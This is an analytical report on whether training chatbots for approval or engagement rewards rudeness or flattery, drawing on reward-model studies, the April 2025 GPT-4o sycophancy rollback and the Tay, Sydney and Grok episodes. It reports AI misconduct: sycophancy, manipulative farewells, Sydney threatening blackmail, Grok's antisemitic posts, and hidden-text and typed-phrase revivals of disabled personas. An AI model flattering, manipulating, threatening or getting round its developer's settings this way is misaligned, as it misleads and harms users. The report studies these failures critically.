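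On public voting sites, raters select themselves. Fradkin and colleagues point out that Arena's data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that its users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. They may also be testing the models instead of doing real tasks. Someone testing what a chatbot will say might enjoy an insult that would annoy a person who needs help with a lease.

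When people who enjoy mockery vote more often than others, the effect can be the same as if there were more of them. If the 15% who enjoy mockery voted two and a half times as often as everyone else, they would cast 31% of the votes, and the brash answer would win.

### Contempt that comes with wit

Raters judge whole answers, so they may reward contempt they dislike if it comes with something they enjoy. Suppose contempt lowers an answer's reward by 0.2 and wit raises it by 0.6. Suppose also that half of the model's answers are brash, and that 80% of the brash answers are witty but only 20% of the polite ones are.

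| Type of answer | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.3 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brash and witty | 0.4 | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| Brash and plain | −0.2 | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Polite and witty | 0.6 | 10% | 27% | 64% |
| Polite and plain | 0 | 40% | 15% | 1% |

Before training, the average reward is 0.28 for brash answers and 0.12 for polite ones. Moderate training (β = 0.3) therefore raises the share of brash answers from 50% to 58%, although raters would prefer the same jokes without the contempt. Stronger training (β = 0.1) lowers the share to 35%, because answers that are both witty and polite have the highest reward.

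That reversal depends on whether the model can separate the two traits. If only one in a thousand of its original answers were both witty and polite, with plain polite answers making up the difference, the stronger training would raise the share of brash answers to 96%. Confidence could have the same effect as wit if the model's contemptuous answers sounded confident and its polite ones were full of qualifications.

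Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general result behind this example. Light training increases any behaviour that goes with a higher reward in the original model's answers, whatever the reason for the link. If p is the share of brash answers, the change is roughly:

change in p ≈ (1/β) × p × (1 − p) × (average reward of brash answers − average reward of polite answers)

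At β = 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 4 percentage points in the example, and the exact rise is 3.8. The approximation gets worse as training gets stronger. A model that is almost never brash changes little at first because the p × (1 − p) term is small.

### When offended users leave

If a developer trains on its users' votes, the audience can become more favourable to brashness without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a company with 10,000 users releases a slightly snarky model. At first, 15% of users enjoy mockery. Each month, 10% of the users who prefer politeness leave, but only 2% of those who enjoy mockery do.

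| Month | Polite-leaning users | Fans of mockery | Fans' share | Votes for the brash answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 15% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 6,197 | 1,412 | 19% | 49.3% |
| 6 | 4,517 | 1,329 | 23% | 51.4% |
| 12 | 2,401 | 1,177 | 33% | 56.4% |

After a year, the brash answer wins comfortably, even though there are fewer fans than when the company started. The company would surely notice that it had also lost almost two-thirds of its users.

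The problem is harder to notice if new users replace the ones who leave. Suppose the company always has 10,000 users and 15% of newcomers enjoy mockery. Fans of mockery still pass 20% of the audience in the sixth month, because they stay longer. They make up 25% after a year, and their share eventually settles at about 47%. The total number of users never falls, so the company might see rising approval of brash answers and conclude that tastes had changed.

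These figures hold the departure rates constant, but retraining on the remaining users' votes could make the model ruder and drive more people away. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows mathematically how such a loop can reinforce itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar loop in speech recognition. Non-native speakers give up on a product that misunderstands them, so more of its training data comes from native speakers and it gets even worse for non-native speakers. Competition could add to the effect, since each company learns only from the people who chose its product. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) calls the result overspecialisation.

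It is still unclear how many people would leave a chatbot because of its tone. *RAW* (2026), a paper on how users react when a model refuses a request, cites a finding that a single failure to make progress preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot. This suggests that some users leave before casting many votes, but the finding concerns unhelpful answers rather than rude ones. The three-week experiment with a challenging assistant doesn't settle the question either, because that assistant was civil and participants earned a bonus for staying.

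### What has to be true

This can happen only if the model sometimes writes brash answers that people can reward. That reward also has to outweigh anything else in training that discourages brashness, such as a safety score or instructions for raters to mark insults down.

Each route also depends on something a developer could measure. A minority can outvote a majority with a mild preference only if the minority is large and consistent enough, and 30% may be far too high an estimate of its size. Almost nobody in PRISM asked for an impolite model, although people may choose insults more often than they request them. An unrepresentative group of raters matters only if it includes enough extra fans of the brash style to change which style wins. Rewarding wit or confidence can also reinforce contempt, but only while the model seldom shows those traits politely. Lost users matter only if offended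 users leave faster than fans and the developer trains on the votes of those who remain.

### Bland and flattering answers can win too

These formulas don't refer to rudeness, so the same process can also favour a bland persona. Suppose half the audience likes warm answers and dislikes brash ones, and the other half has the opposite tastes. Each half chooses its favourite over a bland answer 60% of the time, but chooses the bland answer over the style it dislikes 90% of the time. The bland answer is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the others in 65% of comparisons. With β at 0.1 and all three styles equally likely at the start, training would make the model bland 99.6% of the time.

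*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of pooling helps explain why some models feel like "the safe average", even when they weren't trained to be cautious. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the outcome "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in one size. When people have strong and opposite tastes, the result may be more likely to be bland than brash, because a compromise offends fewer people.

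Flattery can win in the same way as brashness. If 70% of raters choose a candid answer over a flattering one 60% of the time, and the other 30% choose the flattering one 90% of the time, the flattering answer gets 55% of the votes.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged a right one. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user's mistake got a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the rest.

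## Does optimising for approval or engagement reward insults or flattery?

Optimising for approval mostly rewards flattery. People vote slightly more often for answers that flatter them, and they rate an assistant lower when it pushes back. Engagement is harder to interpret, because a message that annoys someone can still get a reply. People seem to reward hostility mainly when it is aimed at someone else.

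### What flattery earns in a vote

In a June 2026 analysis of 49,383 HUMAINE votes, Prolific looked at what winning answers had in common. An AI judge scored the conversations on fourteen qualities, including sycophancy and substance, Prolific's term for how well the answers achieved the user's goal. Prolific then calculated an *odds ratio* for each quality, which is the factor by which an answer's odds of winning change when its lead on that quality grows by one standard deviation, a measure of how much such leads typically vary.

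| Quality | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest (controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. With a ratio of 1.12, making one of two evenly matched answers more sycophantic by one standard deviation raises its chance of winning from 50% to 53%.

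In the pooled figures, sycophantic answers might win because people vote for flattery, or because the models that flatter most are also better in other ways. To separate these explanations, Prolific used the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model an overall strength, then checked whether the more sycophantic answer won more often than the two models' strengths predicted. It did, but the effect was about 60% smaller than in the pooled figures. This drop implies that the stronger models in these votes were somewhat more sycophantic. Prolific instead attributes it to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose often, so their flattery would make sycophancy look *less* rewarding than it is. The controlled figure is still the better estimate of how flattery itself affects votes.

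The gap between 1.12 and 1.33 could matter a lot in training. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, training raises such odds to the tenth power. If two answers were equally likely before training, an odds ratio of 1.12 would make the more flattering one about three times as likely as the other, while 1.33 would make it 17 times as likely. The odds ratio for substance, 1.28, would make the more substantial answer 12 times as likely. A developer that trains on pooled votes without correcting for model strength could therefore produce a much more flattering model than its users' tastes justify.

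All of this depends on the AI judge, which may miss subtle flattery or read a conversation as more agreeable because the user sounds pleased. One of Prolific's own checks suggests caution. An AI model explained why people had made their choices, and Prolific turned the explanations into new features and scored them again without showing who had won. Adding these features made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse, so the explanations were less reliable than they had seemed.

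None of the features that Prolific names measures rudeness. A low sycophancy score doesn't indicate it either, because neither a plain "Eight months is short" nor a rude joke about planning a bookshop on a napkin is flattering. The closest finding is that answers expressing an appropriate amount of doubt were slightly less likely to win (an odds ratio of 0.91), so people seem to reward a model for sounding surer than it should. That could help a brash persona that sounds certain, but a courteous model can sound certain too.

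### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o also made a released model more flattering. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Because they arrived together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also thought ChatGPT's memory of users had made the flattery worse in some cases.

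OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It had not specifically asked its expert testers to look for flattery, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style. Their unease was the only evidence against release, and OpenAI went ahead because the evaluations and a live test were favourable. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company had seen enough to start reversing it.

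In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI promised to let concerns about personality block a release, add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more influence and explain each update's known limitations. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and comment on them.

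The ratings that failed to discourage flattery would probably have discouraged insults. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user the model has just mocked has an obvious reason to give one, while a flattered user has little reason to complain, even if the flattery later leads to a bad decision.

### Disagreement can look like disrespect

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate a model that resists flattery. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three with system prompts and one with no special instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user before raising any doubts, and a strongly sycophantic one never said the user was wrong. In the first of two studies, 200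 Americans each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

The objective version's instructions told it to "Be direct and respectful, not combative." People still gave it only 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with it than with the ordinary version (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). This is consistent with the experiment where over half of participants chose the sycophantic assistant out of three. If people rate civil disagreement as disrespectful, a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to penalise it.

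The objective version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, whereas the sycophantic ones were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain therefore can't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to the cooler manner. They did not test a rude version.

Extra flattery did not measurably raise ratings, as the two sycophantic versions scored about the same as the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, and its answers matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three benchmarks. The versions differed much more in reliability. On a test of factual questions in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%. The ratings came from different conversations, so people may not have encountered these errors. But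 a developer that looked only at approval would have had little reason to prefer the ordinary version to the strongly sycophantic one, which nearly always gave in.

Engagement also did not rise with approval. People exchanged about as many messages with the objective version (3.57 rounds per topic) as with the strongly sycophantic one (3.28), and the difference could easily be chance. In the second study, 198 people revised emails with one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so lower approval did not mean worse help.

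### How reward models score rudeness

Researchers can also test a reward model directly by giving it an answer and reading the score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten public reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and a capitalised swear word scored −9.31, close to the scores for slurs and words for violent crimes.

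These scores suggest that a foul-mouthed persona would not do well, but they are a crude test of rudeness. "Pathologist" scored −9.25, presumably because it is an odd answer to the question. Christian and colleagues also found that reward models gave low scores to mentions of some groups, including Black people and Jews, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. A reward model that penalises the name of a group may give low scores to kind remarks about its members as well as to insults.

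Whole sentences provide a fairer test, though there are few examples. In one from *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), a user asks for replies in the style of Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. A cheerful greeting ranks above "Oh, great. Another person who wants to talk to me." The two replies differed most in how well they avoided seeming rude, so politeness may have counted against the style the user had asked for.

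Larger datasets show at most a slight lean in the same direction. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found slightly more joy and love in the answers people chose and slightly more anger in the ones they rejected. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment and examined 84 features of the answers, including politeness. The shortcuts they singled out were preferences for longer, more complex answers and for answers that did what the user asked, not for polite ones.

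The preference for compliance could still affect insults. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models easily predicted that a compliant answer would win, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal. Such a reward model might score a requested roast above a polite refusal. Training on those scores would make a chat model better at insulting people who ask for it, without making it ruder to anyone else.

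The evidence on flattery is less uniform. In the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained, sycophancy made little difference overall. The models were worse at predicting people's choices when only the preferred answer accepted the user's view of a situation without question. By contrast, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gave sycophancy a positive weight even though no users had rated the answers. It learned from the judgements of Gemma, a Google model following Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model can therefore favour flattery even without an audience that enjoys it. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive a positive weight.

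Researchers look for flattery more often than for rudeness. The reward-model tests in *BiasReducer* (2026) include a benchmark that covers seven kinds of superficial bias: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. A reward model that rewarded some mockery could pass all seven tests.

### Longer conversations and return visits

A developer can also train a model on users' behaviour instead of their stated preferences. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tried this at Chai Research, whose app offers conversations with fictional characters, friends and mentors. Their chatbot, fine-tuned on novels, generated four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model selected the one to send.

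The researchers trained three reward models: one to predict whether the user would keep talking, one to predict whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a new one, and one to predict both. They gave a chatbot using each model to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
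|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training for longer conversations produced longer conversations, but training for acceptable replies did about twice as much to bring people back. Insults would probably score differently under the two goals. Suppose a character insults a user, who writes "Excuse me?" and then leaves after the character apologises. The simplest version of Chai's labelling counts a reply as engaging if the user answers it, so the insult gets a good label and the apology a bad one. Requiring at least two further messages from the user would give both a bad label, and Irvine and colleagues found that this rule worked better. Offended users can also object by pressing the button for a new reply.

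Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether their chatbot became ruder, kinder or more flattering. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to manner, since making the chatbot one second slower shortened conversations by 3%. In another test, a reward model trained to avoid replies rated one or two stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to favour four-star replies had no clear effect. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than producing outstanding ones, which would count against insults if most users rated them badly.

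In the experiment on emotionally manipulative farewells, De Freitas and colleagues had participants chat with a friendly companion app for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Some participants got a threatening reply in which the companion grabbed their arm and said "No, you're not going."

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
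| The threat | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The threat got people to write more, but the hint worked much better, so a developer that tried many tactics and kept the most engaging would have chosen the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words, but not why they stayed longer. Among participants who wrote back after the threat, about a third reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo...". *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) defines engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, so a burst of angry replies would count for less than if engagement were measured by the number of messages.

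Expressions of affection and grandiose claims are also associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient or attributed grand significance to something. These correlations don't establish that such messages prolong conversations, since people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up romance. The participants were also unusually heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

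None of these studies measured how much people use companion characters that are hostile by design, such as a school bully or a cold-hearted villain. Heavy use would be hard to interpret, because someone who spends an hour arguing with a villain may like the story and still want the app's default character to be kind.

### Winning over a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models compete for attention. They had two small public models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 invented characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

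After training with comments, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's did so 52.4% of the time. El and Zou looked for side effects by having GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harmful content.

| Share of messages with this problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
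| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The trained models became more persuasive and, on most measures, less truthful. The main exception was Llama, whose posts won more often and contained less disinformation. The paper's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms.

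El and Zou did not check for insults, so populist rhetoric is the closest measure of hostility. In their example, the original model calls a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions warn of "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The message becomes more hostile to the candidate's opponents but isn't rude to the voters it is meant to win over.

The audience was simulated with AI, and its choices may not match what real voters prefer. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). That supports the reported gains in persuasion, but El and Zou did not ask real voters whether they preferred the more divisive messages.

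### The comparison with social media

The best reason to expect engagement to reward insults comes from social media, where hostile posts can attract a lot of attention. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content at random in people's real Facebook, Twitter and YouTube feeds for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements, and their own writing became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, even when reading it does not make them better off.

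This experiment is strong evidence that hostility can hold attention, because the researchers changed what people saw and measured what they did. Curiosity also held people in the farewell experiment, where a hint of a secret worked better than a threat. But more people see an insult in a feed than in a private chat. Suppose 10,000 people see a post that mocks one man. If 200 of them reply or share it and the man closes his account, the site gains 200 responses and loses one user. If a chatbot mocks him in private, he is the only person who can react.

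Unpleasantness is also easier to tolerate in a feed than in a chatbot. Someone who dislikes a post can scroll to another author, but a chatbot's next answer will have the same manner as its last. Insults in a feed also usually come from strangers, and people may find these easier to dismiss than contempt from an assistant they have asked for help.

The difference shrinks when a chatbot has onlookers. Grok, which xAI has at times instructed to be engaging, replies publicly on X, where other users can enjoy an insult aimed at someone else. Private conversations can also reach an audience when users post screenshots. A company that counted this publicity as a success might tolerate a ruder model than it would if it relied only on its users' ratings.

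The comparison also holds better for insults aimed at someone outside the conversation. When a chatbot tells a user that his sister "can't bear to watch you take a risk", the user, much like the reader of a hostile post, can enjoy the contempt without being its target.

### Flattering an angry user

This suggests that flattery could produce hostility. If a user is furious with his sister, the most agreeable reply is to be furious with her too. A model trained to please him might insult her without having learned that people generally like insults.

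One of the benchmarks that Naveed and Fain used comes close to testing this. It takes conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and presents each one twice, once from each side. The usual verdict in the narrator's favour, "Not the Asshole", implies that the other person is at fault. The strongly sycophantic version sided with *both* narrators in this way in 63% of conflicts, compared with 25% for the ordinary version and 19% for the objective one.

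A model can take a user's side without showing contempt for the other person. It could tell the user he did nothing wrong and add that his sister probably means well. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o apparently went further by fuelling users' anger, but OpenAI did not say whether the model had insulted the people they were angry with.

Flattery can also change how users feel about a conflict. Naveed and Fain cite experiments in which sycophantic AI made people surer of their own position in personal disputes and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a study in which sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme. However, when Ibrahim and colleagues told a sycophantic assistant not to disparage anybody, its users blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral assistant did. Developers may therefore be able to offer support without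 encouraging contempt, at least in a single conversation.

Over a longer conversation, anger could escalate, with the model matching the user's tone and the user taking this as permission to go further. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) cites research in which distress grew when replies mirrored a person's mood instead of challenging it. That research concerned distress, so a similar effect on hostility is a guess.

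Even if this happens, the default persona need not become abrasive. A reward model scores an answer together with the user's message, so it can learn to reward hostility only when the user is already hostile. Someone who calmly asks about a bookshop lease would then still get a courteous reply. The separation might not be perfect, because training on one kind of conversation can affect others, as it did when Meta sought more hearts and its chatbot became bubblier with everyone. And if the model answers in public, everyone else can read its reply to the angry user.

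## Why did Tay, Sydney and Grok turn abrasive?

No public evidence suggests that training on users' approval made any of these three chatbots abrasive. Tay copied people who were baiting it, and Grok's worst outburst followed instructions from its developer. Sydney's hostility is the hardest to explain, though it seems to have begun before the chatbot had many users. Audiences did supply much of the hostile text that Tay and Grok picked up, and some people missed the abrasive versions once they were gone.

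Each possible cause should produce different evidence. If a developer had rewarded insults because users liked them, the chatbot would probably have grown ruder over successive rounds of training. If the chatbot was imitating its users, it should have been rudest where they were hostile. An instruction can change a chatbot's manner within hours, and removing it should reverse the change. An owner's taste can affect the model only through training or instructions, so the evidence for it is mostly timing, such as new instructions appearing days after the owner complains.

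### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for an audience of 18- to 24-year-olds. Tay wrote like a 19-year-old American and learned from its conversations. Its slogan was "The AI with zero chill". Some users soon sent it racist and sexist messages, and it sent similar ones to other people. Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Many of the worst tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat after them. It is still unclear whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned, but either way it was imitation and didn't depend on anyone liking the result. Some of the worst tweets were not repeated from users, as when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered, "It was made up".

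Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay: Microsoft issues apology over racist chatbot fiasco*. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, said in a statement quoted by Neowin (2016) that Microsoft had built filters, tested Tay with diverse groups and expected it to improve through more interaction. That plan depended on people talking to Tay in good faith. Xiaoice, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that informed Tay's development, had about 40 million users, apparently without a major incident. Xiaoice operated in China, so it had a different audience and may also have had different filters.

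When journalists noticed several nearly identical, diplomatic tweets from Tay and suspected that Microsoft's staff were editing the account, some users protested on Tay's behalf under the slogan "#JusticeForTay".

### Sydney

Sydney was the code name of the chat feature that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Unlike Tay, it became hostile to the people it was talking to. It told one user, who had published its hidden instructions, that "my rules are more important than not harming you", and it threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail. But it also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him, so its persona is better described as unstable than as consistently abrasive.

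The timing of Sydney's hostility is evidence against the idea that audience reward caused it. Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India, and in November 2022 a user there complained about its behaviour on the company's support forum. In the exchange the user posted, Sydney called them "either desperate or delusional". If the exchange is genuine, Sydney was hostile about three months before the public preview, so it can't have learned this from the preview's users.

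Microsoft said that long conversations could "confuse" Sydney and lead to answers in "a tone that we did not intend". This is consistent with a form of imitation, since a chat model continues the conversation it is given, and a quarrel makes more quarrelling likely. Ten days after the release, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. The limit would have cut most quarrels short, but it would also have hidden any other problem that took time to develop, so it does not confirm this explanation.

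Many users were furious about the limits. They called the chatbot "useless", and some said that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. One man set up a website called "Bring Sydney Back", which used hidden text to revive the persona. But the limits also ended long conversations and stopped the chatbot from discussing its feelings, so the protesters may have missed its company rather than its threats, and nobody seems to have counted how many there were. Microsoft later relaxed the limit to 30 turns but did not bring Sydney back as the default.

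In August 2024 a user showed that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate Sydney, including a rant about Roose. A base model has not yet had preference optimisation, so the imitation presumably came from text about Sydney in its training data. Later models can learn to imitate an abrasive chatbot from publicity about it.

### Grok as a rebellious alternative

xAI made Grok edgy before it had an audience. When the company introduced Grok in November 2023, it said it had modeled it on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, designed it to answer "with a bit of wit" and given it "a rebellious streak". Elon Musk, xAI's owner, promoted it as more willing than its rivals to answer "spicy" questions. He and the company may have chosen this persona because they guessed people would enjoy it.

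In an early example shared by an X employee, someone asked for a vulgar answer about when to listen to Christmas music. Grok replied "whenever the hell you want" and suggested an unpleasant use of a candy cane for anyone who disagreed. The journalist Elizabeth Lopatto found Grok unfunny and noticed that it was never aggressive toward the person asking the question. It insulted people outside the conversation instead, and gave the user the style they had requested.

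Users could also switch on a "Fun Mode", which called itself "edgy". xAI removed the switch in December 2024, but users could still activate the mode by typing "activate fun mode", according to *Just Asking Questions* (2025). xAI later offered an "unhinged" mode and a cast of characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website revealed the instructions xAI had written for several of these characters, including one that called for an "ELEVATED and WILD voice".

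xAI did tone down one character because users objected. Bad Rudy, a red panda added in July 2025, frequently insulted users and tried to recruit them into a gang. Even users who had chosen to talk to a rude character could find him too abrasive.

### Musk's complaints and Grok's instructions

Musk's influence is easiest to see in Grok's politics. After its release to subscribers in December 2023, Grok gave progressive answers on subjects such as climate change and transgender identity, and Musk promised "immediate action" to make it more neutral. In June 2025 he accused it of "parroting legacy media". That month he also asked for what he called "politically incorrect facts" to train it on, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025). If xAI used such statements, X's users may have shaped Grok by writing its training data,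 without rating its answers. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the company has disclosed so little about that data.

Within weeks, in early July, xAI gave Grok new instructions to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who found these instructions more aggressive than earlier ones and thought they echoed Musk's own move to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

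The New York Times tested Grok under successive versions of its instructions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok first said it could not tell without more data. After the "politically incorrect" instruction, it said the left had been. By 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

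This is good evidence that instructions changed what Grok said, and the timing suggests that Musk's taste influenced the instructions. It is weaker evidence that instructions changed Grok's tone, because the ones xAI published encouraged edgy opinions but not insults.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok's best-known outburst came days after Musk announced an improvement to it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and PolitiFact recount most of the sequence of events.

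| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| 6–7 July | xAI adds the published instructions about media bias and political incorrectness |
| 7 July, about 11 pm Pacific time | A separate update brings back old instructions for Grok's account on X |
| 8 July | The account posts antisemitic messages and praises Hitler, and xAI disables it after the update has been live for 16 hours |
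| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and identifies three lines in the old instructions |

During those hours Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made some of its Nazi references unprompted. xAI looked for the cause through *ablation*, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and blamed three instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the answer. The third was to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and avoid repeating information from the original post.

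Suppose three people on X are mocking a baker for her accent, and one of them asks Grok what it thinks. The instruction about tone pushes Grok towards mockery, and the one about offence removes a reason to hold back. Since Grok must be engaging without repeating what others have written, the easiest reply may be a new and sharper insult. That insult then becomes part of the conversation and can set the tone for Grok's next reply.

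xAI's account is similar. It said the instructions had led Grok to set aside its "core values" to make replies engaging, and to reinforce the leanings of earlier posts, including hate speech. It singled out the instruction to follow a post's tone. The company did not describe a separate effect for the line about offending people, although that line most resembles what Musk had publicly asked for.

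Musk's explanation was that Grok was too compliant. This fits the cases where users baited Grok, but not the posts nobody requested. xAI's explanation covers more of the unrequested posts, because Grok could pick up the tone of a conversation even when the person addressing it had asked for nothing offensive.

### What the tests of the three lines establish

The speed of the change is the strongest evidence against audience reward as the cause. Grok's account turned hostile within hours of an update to its instructions, far too soon for xAI to have retrained the model on users' ratings. The instruction to be engaging acted somewhat like an audience, because Grok had to predict what people would find engaging, but this didn't require anyone to rate its replies.

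It is harder to tell from the tests how much each line contributed. xAI did not publish its results, but invented figures can illustrate why. Suppose it ran the same 1,000 hostile conversations through several versions of the instructions.

| Instructions in use | Hateful replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All three lines | 60 |
| Without the line about tone | 5 |
| Without the line about offence | 20 |
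| Without the line about engagement | 25 |
| None of the three | 1 |

Removing the line about tone prevents 55 hateful replies, removing the one about offence prevents 40, and removing the one about engagement prevents 35. These add up to 130, more than twice the total number of hateful replies. The lines cause hateful replies in combination, so subtraction can't show how much each one contributed.

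Such a test also uses the same model throughout, so it cannot measure the effect of Grok's training. If another company's model gave only two hateful replies per 1,000 with all three lines, Grok's training would also deserve much of the blame. xAI maintained that the instructions were at fault, not the underlying model. The Decoder was sceptical and traced the episode to Musk's wish to give Grok his own politics. Outsiders could not settle the matter because xAI had published little about how it trained Grok. Earlier training, perhaps including preference optimisation, may have made the model more likely to follow a hostile tone, even if it did not make the model hostile by default.

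Outsiders could not have foreseen the problem either. Willison pointed out that the line about telling it "like it is" did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so those prompts were either different from the instructions Grok was following on X or only part of them. He suggested that xAI publish every new prompt automatically.

xAI called the three lines "deprecated", which implies that Grok had used them before. One reply from March 2025, which Migliarini and others later included in a dataset of Grok's posts, opens with "Yo, dipshit" and goes on to explain why a Pentagon web page had disappeared. An older prompt may have encouraged that tone, or Grok may simply have been copying the person it was answering.

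### The apology and the revised prompt

xAI apologised for "horrific behavior", removed the old code and published a new system prompt. According to The Decoder, the revised instructions told Grok to assume bias in posts by X users as well as in the media, and to avoid engaging directly with people who seemed to be provoking or manipulating it. They still told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims backed by evidence.

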